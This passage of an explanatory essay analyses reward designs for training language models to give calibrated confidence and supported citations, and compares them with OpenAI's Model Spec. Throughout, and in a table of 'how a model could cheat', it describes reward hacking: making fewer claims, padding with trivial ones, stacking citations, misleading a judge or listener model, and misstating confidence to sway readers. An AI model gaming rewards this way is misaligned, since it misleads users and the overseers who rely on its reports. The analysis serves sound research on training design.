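An answer key is enough to train a model to give confidence numbers, but checking whether a cited page supports a claim requires a judge. The judge would usually be another model, since people are too slow for a large training run. Rewarding only right answers can't be relied on to improve citations, since it hadn't clearly improved those of the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested.

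The easiest way for a model to earn a reward for citation support is to claim less. Suppose a model could make ten claims about food poisoning. The pages it cites certainly support four simple ones, and each of the other six has a 60% chance of being supported. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, making all ten scores 76% on average, while making only the four simple ones scores 100%. The reader then misses the other six claims, which probably took the most work to find.

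Rewarding the number of supported claims has the opposite effect. The model would make all ten claims and could add any number of trivial ones, such as that the CDC is an American agency. Subtracting a point for each unsupported claim would discourage claims with less than a 50% chance of support, but trivial claims would still earn full marks. To prevent padding, the trainer would need a separate list for each question of the points a good answer must cover.

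A model can also raise its score by citing more pages. If each page independently has a 60% chance of supporting a claim, and one supporting page is enough, the claim passes 60% of the time with one citation, 84% with two and 94% with three. But on average two in five citations still don't support the claim, and the reader has more pages to open. Scoring each citation separately removes the advantage of adding more, though it could also discourage the model from citing a second, independent source.

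The judge's mistakes also affect the reward. A model trained against a judge as weak as the checker that Abbas and colleagues used could learn wording that misleads the judge. Even a judge that made no mistakes about whether a source supports a claim would accept a forum post as readily as the original study if both gave the same figure, so the trainer would need a separate reward for citing better sources.

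Some parts of a provenance statement are easier to check. A program can compare "I opened nine pages" with the log of the model's searches, which makes it hard for the model to earn a reward with a false count. The model could still open nine pages without using them, just to make the statement true.

A trainer would have to compare several of the model's answers to find out whether it used a page. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures of language models are visible only in such comparisons. It treats calibration as part of a more general goal of making a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour. "I took this from the CDC page" also describes the model's behaviour, so a trainer could reuse the earlier test with altered pages and reward the model only if its answer changes with the page.

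This test could teach a model to copy even absurd claims from a page. A better version would also reward answers that give both figures and point out the conflict. Pres and colleagues recommend training for accuracy at the same time, because a model can be consistent but useless. For example, a model that ignored every page and always said it was answering from memory would always describe itself accurately.

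### Rewarding the effect on a reader

Confidence numbers and provenance statements both aim for appropriate reliance on a model's answers, and a trainer could also reward that directly. Damani and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin and others in which one model answers, another acts as a listener, and the first model's reward depends on how confident the listener judges it to be.

Developers can score both kinds of statement on the same scale by showing readers an answer, asking how likely it is to be right, and taking the squared error of their estimates. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are right. With confidence numbers, readers on average rate right answers 80% likely to be right and wrong ones 60%. With sources, they rate right answers 85% and wrong ones 50%. If every reader gave exactly these figures, the average error would be 0.14 with numbers and 0.09 with sources,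 so sources would earn the higher reward. Numbers might do better with another chatbot or other readers, and a model trained on this reward could learn to choose whichever form suits the question.

Rewarding a model only for the reader's decision to accept or reject an answer would encourage it to misstate its confidence. Suppose the model gains a point when the reader accepts a right answer, loses one when the reader accepts a wrong answer, and gets nothing when the reader rejects it. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when the reader accepts it. The model should therefore do everything it can to get the answer accepted, including calling it certain. At 40%, it should do everything it can to get the answer rejected. This would lead to the best decisions for readers who lose as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right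 one, but someone who needed 95% certainty for a grant application could no longer tell a 60% answer from a 99% one.

Scoring a model on readers' estimates avoids this problem but creates another. If readers treat "90%" as 80%, a model with an 80% chance of being right scores best by stating 90%. That corrects for the readers it was trained on but misleads anyone who takes the number literally. The correction could also fail in another language, since people in Rathi and colleagues' experiment relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English.

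Real readers are slow and expensive, so a trainer would probably use a second model as the listener in place of a reader, as in the 2024 method. The model being trained would then learn to exploit the listener's weaknesses. For example, if the listener gave as much weight to reworded copies as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, the model could get a high reward by citing three versions of one press release. A listener that opened every link would be stricter, but it would poorly predict people's reactions because most people don't open links.

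| What earns the reward | What the trainer needs | How a model could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | An answer key | Guess, and sound certain |
| An accurate confidence number, alone | An answer key | Give wrong answers and mark them 0% |
| A right answer and an accurate number | An answer key | Answer vaguely, if the marking allows it |
| A supported citation | The cited pages and a judge | Make only easy claims, add citations, or mislead the judge |
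| A reader's accurate estimate | An answer key and readers | Exploit the habits of those readers |

The method in the third row is the safest of these and has the best experimental support, but it works only for questions with a known answer. Training on citation support is useful for long reports and new research questions, because a trainer can judge whether a source supports a claim without knowing whether the claim is true. A developer could train with both methods and use real readers only for testing, which would make it harder for the model to learn how to persuade them.

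### OpenAI's written instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It also tells them to be more explicit when they are less sure and when a mistake would do more harm. This guidance agrees with the earlier calculation of when an answer is worth checking.

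The document also ranks five outcomes, from a confident right answer (best) to a confident wrong answer (worst). The table compares this ranking with two of the rewards. It counts "confident" as 100% and "hedged" as 50%, and gives zero points for declining to answer.

| Outcome, best first | Reward for right answers only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 1 | 0.75 |
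| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 |
| Confident wrong answer | 0 | −1 |

The combined reward ranks the outcomes in the same order as OpenAI does, while the usual reward gives several of them the same score. But the ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. With the scores in the last column, the model should decline if its chance of being right is below 25%, hedge if it is between 25% and 75%, and answer confidently if it is higher. If a confident wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the ranking would be the same, but the model should hedge until its chance of being right reached about 92%.

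The *Model Spec* lists several causes of uncertainty, including gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information, and questions about the future. A percentage alone wouldn't tell readers whether a figure is uncertain because it may be out of date, in which case they can look for a newer one, or because it is a forecast that they can't check yet.

Some of its example answers express doubt or give sources in ordinary language. When a user reports getting dizzy on standing up, the approved answer describes a drop in blood pressure as the typical cause, while the rejected one simply states that the user has this condition. Another approved answer, about a baseball team, dates its list of players to August 2023. A third quotes an OpenAI document and includes a citation.

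Under a separate rule against lying, models should be open about their knowledge, confidence and actions. A model that said "I looked this up" when it knew it hadn't searched would break the rule. A model that mistook a recalled claim for a retrieved one would mislead the reader just as much, but it wouldn't be lying, because the rule counts an untrue statement as a lie only if it is intentional. Preventing that mistake depends on training and record-keeping.

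The rule against lying also has more authority than the one on uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five levels of authority. The instruction to express uncertainty is at the lowest level, while the rule against lying is one level higher, and only explicit instructions can override it. In August 2026, OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

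Models may not follow a published rule. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. Testing whether the models hedge by the right amount would require many answers, as any test of calibration does.
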